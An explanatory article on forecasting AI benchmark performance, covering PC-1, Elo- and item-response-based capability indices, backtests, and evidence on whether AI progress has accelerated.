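When Pimpale and colleagues test the method on a benchmark, they leave that benchmark out of PC-1, because otherwise PC-1 would be calculated partly from the score they want to predict. Even if six standardised benchmarks were uncorrelated, their equally weighted sum would correlate at 1/√6, or about 0.41, with each of them.

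A one-step forecast would instead fit an S-shaped curve directly to benchmark scores by date. The two-step method also gives an S-shaped curve over time, since substituting the line into the curve gives σ(cbt + ca + d), but it can use more data. The line can include frontier models that nobody has run on the target benchmark, and the curve can include models that were never on the frontier. This matters most for new agent benchmarks, which have results for only a few models.

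### An invented example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the frontier's PC-1 score is 0 in January 2025 and rises by 1.2 a year, and that the score on some benchmark is σ(1.5 × PC-1 − 1). In January 2026, PC-1 is 1.2, so the benchmark score is σ(0.8), or 69%. The next table also shows the benchmark score if PC-1 grows a little more slowly or quickly.

| PC-1 growth per year | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Date of reaching 90% |
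|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% | 59% | 85% | May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 27% | 69% | 93% | October 2026 |
| 1.5 | 27% | 78% | 97% | June 2026 |

The three forecasts are 19 points apart after one year but only 12 points apart after two, because the curve flattens near the top. A forecast with the wrong growth rate can therefore look accurate once scores are close to the maximum. The error is easier to see in the predicted dates, since the slowest forecast reaches 90% nearly a year after the fastest.

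### The backtest

A backtest fits a forecasting method to earlier data and scores it on later data. Pimpale and colleagues ran one on 38 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with the leaderboard's six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH, GPQA, MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

The method was tested with expanding windows. It was fitted to the earliest models and used to predict the next group. That group was then added to the data, and the method was refitted to predict the group after that. Each prediction therefore used only results from earlier models.

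The table shows typical errors (RMSE) on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.068 is 6.8 percentage points. In the first column of errors, the forecaster knows the new model's actual predictor value, such as its PC-1 score. In the second, the forecaster knows only the release date and has to forecast PC-1 or Elo from it.

| Predictor | Error when its value is known | Error when starting from the release date |
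|---|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 | 0.082 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 0.080 | 0.095 |
| Log compute | 0.102 | – |
| Release date alone | 0.146 | 0.125 |

Forecasting through PC-1 gives the smallest error in both columns. Its error is about a third lower than that of forecasting directly from the date, and about a seventh lower than that of forecasting through Elo.

The two columns don't seem to cover the same set of predictions, because predictions from release date alone have a smaller error in the second column. That column probably covers mainly frontier models, whose scores follow release date more closely. The difference between the columns is therefore not a reliable measure of how much error the first step adds.

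The comparison with Elo is also somewhat biased towards PC-1, because the PC-1 scores and the target come from the same leaderboard, with the same testing software and similar kinds of question, whereas Elo comes from users' votes. With so few models, the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be due to chance.

A more serious limit is that some of the windows were only two months long, which is too short for a wrong growth rate to matter much. In the invented example, the three growth rates give scores between 32% and 35% in March 2025, but between 59% and 78% in January 2026. A forecast for the next year could therefore be off by more than the 8 points found in the backtest.

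The backtest also used a leaderboard that covered only open models, so the "best model at the time" was the best open one. The leaderboard did not include the leading commercial models, which Pimpale and colleagues most wanted to forecast.

### Why the published forecasts used Elo

Pimpale and colleagues' main forecasts are for three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert gets 1.

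For these forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, even though PC-1 had done better in the backtest. They chose Elo because the leading commercial models lacked the complete set of benchmark scores that PCA needs, but nearly all of them had Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena.

Missing scores are still a problem, even though developers now report many more results. Qwen3.5's developers published scores on 40 language benchmarks, and Kimi K2.5's developers published scores on 43. But developers choose different benchmarks, and 77% of the cells in the 84 × 133 matrix from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* are empty.

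### Forecasts and outcomes

Each forecast assumes a level of elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model. Part of that effort goes into the scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Pimpale and colleagues' low-elicitation forecasts assume a simple scaffold and no extra computation at answer time. For SWE-bench Verified, they are based on 17 models that the team tested itself. The high-elicitation forecasts are based on the best published results.

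The next table compares the forecasts for January 2026 with the best results from about that time. It also gives the median predictions of 421 people who took part in a forecasting survey for the end of 2025. Those predictions, and all the outcomes except the 76.4%, come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast | Outcome | Survey median |
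|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 76.4% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 80.9% | 88% |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | No close match | – |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 82% | 62% |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.13 (elicitation may differ) | 1.1 |

The 76.4% comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which tests every model with the same minimal scaffold, a command line and no other tools. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 76.4%, and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8%. The forecast was about 22 points too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro, first released in March 2025, already scored 54.4% with this scaffold.

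The elicitation matches closely but not exactly. These are reasoning models, and Claude Opus 4.5 used about a million tokens per task. Pimpale and colleagues' low-elicitation forecast assumed no such extra computation, so some of the 22 points may come from longer reasoning instead of a better underlying model.

With high elicitation, the forecast for the same benchmark was 6 points too high. Human forecasts were also too high. The survey median was 88%, and according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the *AI 2027* scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

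Elaborate scaffolds added much less than forecast, which was the biggest surprise. The forecasts implied a 33-point gap between low and high elicitation, but the actual gap was between 4 and 5 points. In Vals AI's later results, some models did worse with more elaborate scaffolds. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with the minimal scaffold but 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with the minimal scaffold and 85.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Newer models have probably learned in training to do much of what early scaffolds did for them.

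However, scores still depend on elicitation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch improved its scaffold and test environments and raised its token limits.

On Cybench, the high-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low, and the human forecasters were 20 points too low. There is no good test of the low-elicitation forecast because the published results differ in too many ways. For instance, TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, while Anthropic reports 76.5% for the same model with ten attempts at each task.

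The RE-Bench forecast was 0.40 too low, and the survey median was almost exactly right. But Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, while the forecast relied on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR acknowledged making little effort to elicit the models' best performance.

### When models reached the thresholds

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach 90% on the first two benchmarks and 1.0, the expert level, on RE-Bench. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeating the forecast on 10,000 random resamples of the data.

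| Threshold | Elicitation | Forecast date | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | High | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | Low | January 2028 | – | By July 2026 |
| Cybench, 90% | High | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Probably February 2026 |
| Cybench, 90% | Low | June 2027 | – | Unclear |
| RE-Bench, 1.0 | Low | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | By the end of 2025 |

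The first forecast was off by about a month. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a snapshot from April 2026, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% and no other model above 90%. Anthropic had not made Mythos Preview generally available at that point. The highest-scoring generally available model that month was Claude Opus 4.7, at 87.6%, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*.

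With a simple scaffold, models passed 90% about a year and a half earlier than forecast. Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), scored 97.0% in Vals AI's test. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored above 96%. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because it is saturated.

On Cybench, the outcome probably came before the 95% interval. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the cybersecurity part of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, lists a score of 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 with one attempt per task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, two months before the interval begins. But Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, so the score guarantees only 87.5% on the full benchmark. Opus 4.6 would need to solve at least one of the other five tasks to reach 90%.

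RE-Bench's interval did contain the outcome, but it is nearly eight years wide, so it would have contained almost any outcome.

A bootstrap measures how much a forecast depends on which models happened to be in the data. It can't account for a change in the trend, because every resample comes from the same period. Bootstrap intervals are therefore too narrow when developers find a new way to improve their models.

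### What the errors reveal about PC-1

The outcomes don't directly test PC-1, because these forecasts didn't use it. The errors could have come from the line fitted to Elo over time, the curve used to predict benchmark scores from Elo, or the assumptions about elicitation. A forecast using PC-1 would have replaced the line and the curve but kept the elicitation assumptions.

Some of the problems would probably have affected PC-1 as well. Nearly all the models behind the forecasts predate the shift to reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts did not account for it and might be too low. Epoch AI later found that progress on its own capability scale had sped up, to 14 points a year for reasoning models compared with 6 for others. A straight line through older PC-1 scores would not have predicted such an acceleration. In the invented example, doubling the growth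 rate from 1.2 to 2.4 a year would raise the January 2026 score from 69% to 93%.

Krakauer's PC-1 scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, show some sign of this acceleration. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 58, GPT-4o (May 2024) scores 86 and o1-preview (September 2024) scores 100. The scores rose by about 24 points a year between the first two models and 42 points a year between the last two. But three models are too few to establish a change in trend. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, also scores 100, and the five benchmarks in this PC-1 had little room left for higher scores.

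Krakauer's data also show why the frontier rule matters. Llama-2-70B-Chat has the lowest score, 0, although it came out four months after GPT-4. A line fitted to all the models would mix progress over time with the gap between open and commercial models.

The second step might have failed because the PC-1 in the backtest summarised tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, none of which involved working as an agent. If developers trained their models especially hard on programming and tool use, SWE-bench scores would rise faster than forecasts based on PC-1. Elo has a similar weakness, because users comparing two chatbot answers don't see how well a model repairs software.

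The backtest therefore remains the best direct evidence of how well PC-1 forecasts. It supports using PC-1 to forecast a few months ahead, as long as developers keep training models in much the same way. The record of the Elo forecasts is a better guide to how large the errors in a year-ahead forecast can be. Two of the three percentage forecasts with a comparable outcome missed by more than 9.5 points, the backtest's typical error.

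### Later forecasts

Recent studies have mostly used PC-1 to predict which tasks will improve as models get better, without predicting when. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) ask whether larger models will be better at imitating people in surveys and psychology experiments. They computed PC-1 from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming benchmarks for 35 base models with up to 70 billion parameters, then compared it with performance on the simulation tasks.

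The correlations between PC-1 and task performance ranged from 0 to 0.85. They were particularly weak for groups of people underrepresented in the models' training text. For a task with a correlation near 0, even a perfect forecast of PC-1 would be useless for predicting performance on that task.

Ziems and colleagues based their extrapolation on compute. They tested 85 small models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and fitted a line relating compute to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts people's answers. Compute explained 97% of the variation in loss for psychology experiments, 88% for predicting how individuals' survey answers change over the years, and 85% for opinion surveys. They then used larger models to estimate how loss translates into accuracy. They expect models to improve quickly with scale on most opinion and behaviour tasks, but found no improvement in imitating human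 biases such as risk aversion. The forecasts depend on both relationships holding far beyond the models tested.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports a larger backtest on the same six benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues used. It also forecasts from compute, but it estimates the frontier as the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed, rather than the score of the single best model. One exceptional model therefore affects the result less.

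The researchers divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on those from the next. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models at or below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary for MATH kept moving up because newer models did better at mathematics than older ones with the same compute. The boundary for IFEval also moved, but less.

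This result is encouraging for forecasts a few months ahead, but the test is easier than it may seem. The researchers checked only amounts of compute that the earlier models covered, so the backtest did not extrapolate to larger models. A boundary that was too high would also pass the 98% check, because the share can't exceed 100%. A second measure, which penalises boundaries that are too high as well as too low, was also stable on those four benchmarks.

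The study also found that PC-1 rises clearly with compute while the second and third components hardly change, which supports forecasting only PC-1. But the results for mathematics show that a trend over time reflects both more compute and better training methods, which may not continue at the same pace. A forecast based on the date assumes that their combined effect will stay the same.

Release date also predicts scores on some benchmarks much better than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures how scores change with the number of tokens a model may use. At the largest token budget, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between release date and success was 0.94 for hacking competitions, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and only 0.07 for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Newer models also tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets. A forecast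 for a reasoning model therefore needs to specify the token budget as well as the date.

To forecast capability by date, Ho and colleagues replaced PC-1 with an item-response scale, which can handle missing scores. Their forecasts also become less accurate when a trend changes. One made in September 2024, just as the first reasoning models appeared, would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed.

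## What happens when the benchmarks saturate or are replaced?

When benchmarks saturate, PC-1 understates the progress of the strongest models, even if they keep improving at a constant rate. When new benchmarks replace the saturated ones, researchers often can't use PC-1 to compare old and new models, because too few models have scores on both sets. Researchers who study trends over several years therefore mostly use item-response models, which estimate the abilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks together. Item-response indices handle saturation much better, but claims that progress has sped up still depend on which models and benchmarks are included and where the analyst places the change.

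### How a ceiling distorts PC-1

Suppose four models have evenly spaced abilities of 0, 2, 4 and 6. They take an easy test with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2. The expected score is σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Standardising each test's scores and running PCA gives both tests a weight of 0.707.

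| Ability | Easy test | Hard test | PC-1 score | Gain in PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 11.9% | −1.94 | – |
| 2 | 88.1% | 50.0% | −0.09 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.13 | 0.23 |

The last gain in ability raises PC-1 only an eighth as much as the first. If the models came out a year apart, a forecaster who plotted PC-1 against time would conclude that progress had almost stopped. Later models could hardly change that impression, because a perfect score on both tests gives a PC-1 of 1.17.

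The explained variance does not reveal this. The two tests correlate at 0.945, so PC-1 explains 97% of the variance. Adding a third test with a difficulty of 6 makes the three gains much more even (1.59, 1.08 and 1.06) but lowers the explained variance to 85%. Anyone choosing benchmarks to maximise explained variance would therefore leave out the third test, even though it improves the scale.

The third test helps only if all four models take it. The weakest would score about 0.2%, and few people would pay to run an old model on a test it is certain to fail.

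### What a logit transformation can repair

In this example, taking logits before the PCA removes the distortion. The logits are 0, 2, 4 and 6 on the easy test and −2, 0, 2 and 4 on the hard test, so each gain in ability now moves PC-1 by 1.10. But the example has exact scores, and real scores near the ceiling are noisy.

The standard error of a logit is about 1/√(np(1−p)) for a test with n questions and a true success rate of p. With 500 questions, it is 0.09 for a model that scores 50% and 0.90 for one that scores 99.8%. The best model in the example would probably make one or two mistakes on the easy test. Making one instead of two raises its logit by 0.70, a third of the distance between neighbouring models. There is also a 29% chance that it makes none, which would make its logit infinite.

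Mistakes in the answer key cause a different problem, because they lower the score a perfect model would get. If 2% of the easy test's official answers are wrong, the two best models score 96.2% and 97.8% instead of 98.2% and 99.8%, and the gap between their logits shrinks from 2 to 0.53. A longer test with the same share of errors would not restore the gap.

Logits also cannot link two benchmarks if no model has taken both. Suppose the two weaker models take only the easy test and the two stronger ones only the hard test. The models with abilities of 2 and 4 then both score 88%, and no transformation of those scores can show which is better. One model taking both tests is enough to link them. If the model with an ability of 2 also takes the hard test, it scores 50%, which is a logit of 0 instead of 2, so the hard test must be 2 units harder. Adding 2 to every logit from the hard test puts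 all four models on one scale.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Ho and colleagues apply this linking to Epoch AI's whole database of benchmark results. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Each model has a single capability, C_m. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep curve, and one that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallow one. The computer chooses all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once so as to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. Release dates and training compute play no part in the fit.

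The method does not need a score for every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so four in five cells of their score matrix were empty. They had about five scores for each number they had to estimate. They required each model to have at least four scores, because a model tested on only one or two benchmarks provides little information for comparing benchmarks.

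The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all of them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving Winogrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65.

The ECI uses the same model on Epoch AI's current set of 41 benchmarks, with different units. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A single value means nothing by itself. Epoch AI refits the index whenever new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

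Saturation makes values on the scale uncertain, even though the scale has no maximum. Suppose a model with an ability of 8 takes the two tests from the earlier example, each with 500 questions. Even if the difficulties are known exactly, its estimated ability has a standard error of about 0.85, compared with 0.08 for a model with an ability of 0. For its subject indices, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the subject. For its general index, it requires four benchmarks, but its description mentions no such range. METR now has its own capability index, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

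A benchmark's difficulty is also hard to estimate when nearly every model fails it, because the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve and the midpoint has to be extrapolated. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

The method also uses whole-benchmark averages, whereas ordinary item-response theory uses the answers to individual questions. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would not change.

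The formula gives each model a single capability value, so it shares PC-1's main limitation. Ho and colleagues call this assumption false but useful. Their index explains an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. They expect the index to correspond roughly to the first component of Epoch AI's PCA.

### Comparing the indices

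The next table compares the item-response index with PC-1 and the other two common ways of putting models on one scale.

| Index | When tests saturate | When scores are missing | Meaning of a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC-1 | Gains shrink towards a fixed maximum | The analyst must fill gaps or drop models | Position relative to the models in the table |
| Weighted average of scores | Gains shrink towards a fixed maximum | Values depend on which tests each model took | Average percentage, if the scores are not standardised |
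| Elo | No maximum, but users must notice the difference | Every model needs votes, but not against every other model | A gap gives the expected share of votes |
| Item-response index | No maximum, but precision requires harder tests | The fit skips the gap, as long as enough tests overlap | A gap between model and benchmark gives an expected score |

A weighted average is the easiest index to explain, but it also fails most easily. In the linking example, it would rate the models with abilities of 2 and 4 as equal because both scored 88%, though on different tests. When every model has taken every test, the average and PC-1 have much the same problem with score ceilings.

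Elo uses the same S-shaped curve as the item-response model. A model with a lead of d points is expected to get 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes, or 64% for a lead of 100. An opponent's rating takes the place of a benchmark's difficulty, so stronger opponents can extend the scale upwards indefinitely. But if both answers are good enough for the user, the vote carries little information about which model is more capable. Elo also needs a steady supply of human votes, whereas Ho and colleagues fit their model to published scores in seconds.

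Ignoring a missing benchmark score is safe only if the reason it's missing has little to do with what the score would have been. Developers may publish a new model's best results and omit the others, which would raise its estimated capability. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It can't fully correct for developers who train towards particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively.

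PC-1 still has an advantage on a complete table of unsaturated tests, because it requires no assumption about the shape of each benchmark's curve and anyone can reproduce it exactly from the benchmark weights. The item-response model is better suited to a decade of results in which GPT-2 and GPT-5 have almost no tests in common.

### Measuring progress across generations

The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year on the Rosetta Stone scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or about 13 points on the ECI. Ho and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, but warned that the extrapolation does not account for what drives progress.

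They gave the scale a more concrete meaning by comparing it with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long people need for it. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. The fitted relationship is

time horizon = exp(3.69 C_m − 4.58)

so a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, which means doubling it roughly every four months.

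The index also makes it possible to estimate algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues used the equation C = k log F + b, where F is training compute. They first estimated k within three Llama families, where the models differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, b measures the quality of a model's training recipe, and among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

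exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year. If this is right, better algorithms alone would have produced more than half of the 0.55 units of annual progress.

The sixfold figure is much less certain than the trend in capability, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Using only the Llama 2 family (k = 0.20) gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 (k = 0.12) gives 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no efficiency progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. They also assumed that k stays the same at every scale and over time, although some algorithmic improvements may help large models more than small ones.

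### Has progress accelerated?

The ratio of two slopes is easier to interpret than a single slope because the arbitrary units cancel out. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the leading models, and in the best fit the lines met in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration.

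They also tried the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration. It gave a false positive 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. When the break can go anywhere, there is often a place where chance makes the second line steeper.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers stronger evidence. It tests how well eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, predict later results, mainly up to six months ahead. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

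This conclusion held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that replaced record-setting models with the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It did not hold on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted best. Models in that benchmark have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such restricted conditions, but notes that the series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

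The three series that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much. The two-line curve also benefited from hindsight, since it was clear by 2026 that reasoning models had been important. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

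### Anthropic's index and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic computes its own version of the index, often called the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Few results connect these benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI values cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

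In that card, from April 2026, Anthropic fitted two lines to its leading models with the break at different releases:

| Break at | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slopes before the break are almost identical, so the ratios differ because of the few models after it. The ratio of 4.28 depends largely on one model, because Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, with no other record-setting model in between.

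A calculation shows how much the choice of breakpoint can matter. Suppose progress follows a line that rises 13.6 points a year, and the newest model is 5.8 points above that line. A second line runs from the breakpoint on the first line to the newest model.

| Breakpoint before the new model | Slope after it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 4½ months | 29.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 months | 48.4 | 3.6 |

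The figures of 13.6 and 5.8 come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which was announced nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated the trend from its leading models up to Opus 4.6 and found that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the trend, within the normal error.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump rather than part of a general acceleration. The two models belong to different product lines, and nine days is too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much with developing Opus 4.7. The frontier rule also counts only leading models, so it included Mythos Preview but excluded the lower-scoring Opus 4.7, which therefore could not lower the measured slope.

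Later evidence points towards a longer-lasting acceleration. In September 2026, Anthropic still reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a larger acceleration. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

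These two statements are less contradictory than they seem. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for most but not all of the increase, AI's contribution is less than a doubling.

The result again depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. Including Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single step less plausible. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

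In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's progress showed no break then but sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025, and its models took the lead. On this reading, each company accelerated once, at a different time, and the frontier did not become four times as fast.

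The second break could then have the same cause as the first, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. METR's explanation, AI assistance with research, would produce a similar bend in the curve, so the index can't distinguish between the two. Doing so would require evidence other than benchmark scores, such as measurements of how much faster Anthropic's researchers work with AI.

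### The spacing between models

An index that ranks models reliably may still mismeasure their rate of progress, because the rate depends on the distances between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used an item-response index to adjust the price of AI services for quality, and found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. When Zhu excluded the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new versions. But the annual trend in prices changed by 0.49 log points, two thirds of its original size.

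Zhu's trend is in prices, but the same problem could affect a trend in capability. A developer whose newest models were trained on some of the benchmark questions would gain a few points without overtaking any competitor, and its trend line would become steeper. A study that checks only whether rankings are stable would miss this.

Pretraining loss is the obvious candidate for a measure that avoids this problem, because it doesn't use benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss trend since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on how fast they advance. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, presented Anthropic's own loss curve and listed drawbacks of using loss. The main one is that loss is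 measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses everything the model gains from it.

The gains can be large. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI values were 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but their AECI values were 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which normally indicates a better model, but its AECI value was 12 points lower.

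These comparisons show that loss alone would have missed most of the progress from reasoning models. They don't show that the AECI measures that progress correctly, because reinforcement learning concentrates on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Kaplan proposes combining several measures. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Each calculates it with its own code, so only the trends are comparable.

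### More than one axis

A single scale works poorly when the index includes people as well as models. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and no better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. If each test-taker has only one ability score, no choice of benchmark difficulties can place people above these models on ARC-AGI and below them on GPQA.

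An extension of the ECI from late summer 2026 therefore uses four abilities. For a benchmark with a guessing rate of c, the expected score is

c + (1 − c)σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where the θs are the test-taker's abilities, the as show how much the benchmark depends on each, and d is its difficulty. The test-takers include nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. The developers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on one ability: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

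The best models probably scored above every human group on the science axis (probabilities of 0.85 to 0.95), though the developers point out that these tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science. On the fluid-intelligence axis, models had probably passed average people but not experts. If the trend stays linear, models will reach individual experts by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028.

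The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis, but the data alone could not determine the axes. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs produced different sets of axes unless the developers added assumptions. They specified that experts do at least as well as less skilled people on every ability, and assumed that each new model in a product line is probably better than the last, by an amount that grows with the time between releases.

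The second assumption is reasonable for filling gaps, but it makes the index less suitable for measuring progress. A new model with few scores will appear to have improved partly because of the assumption itself. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis, and this changed some forecast dates by months or years.

The legacy axis also shows that an item-response model can't make up for missing overlap. The eight benchmarks that define this axis most clearly haven't been run on the current leading models. The last models tested, from mid-2024 or earlier, already scored about 90%, so people's apparent lead over AI on this axis may reflect the missing results.
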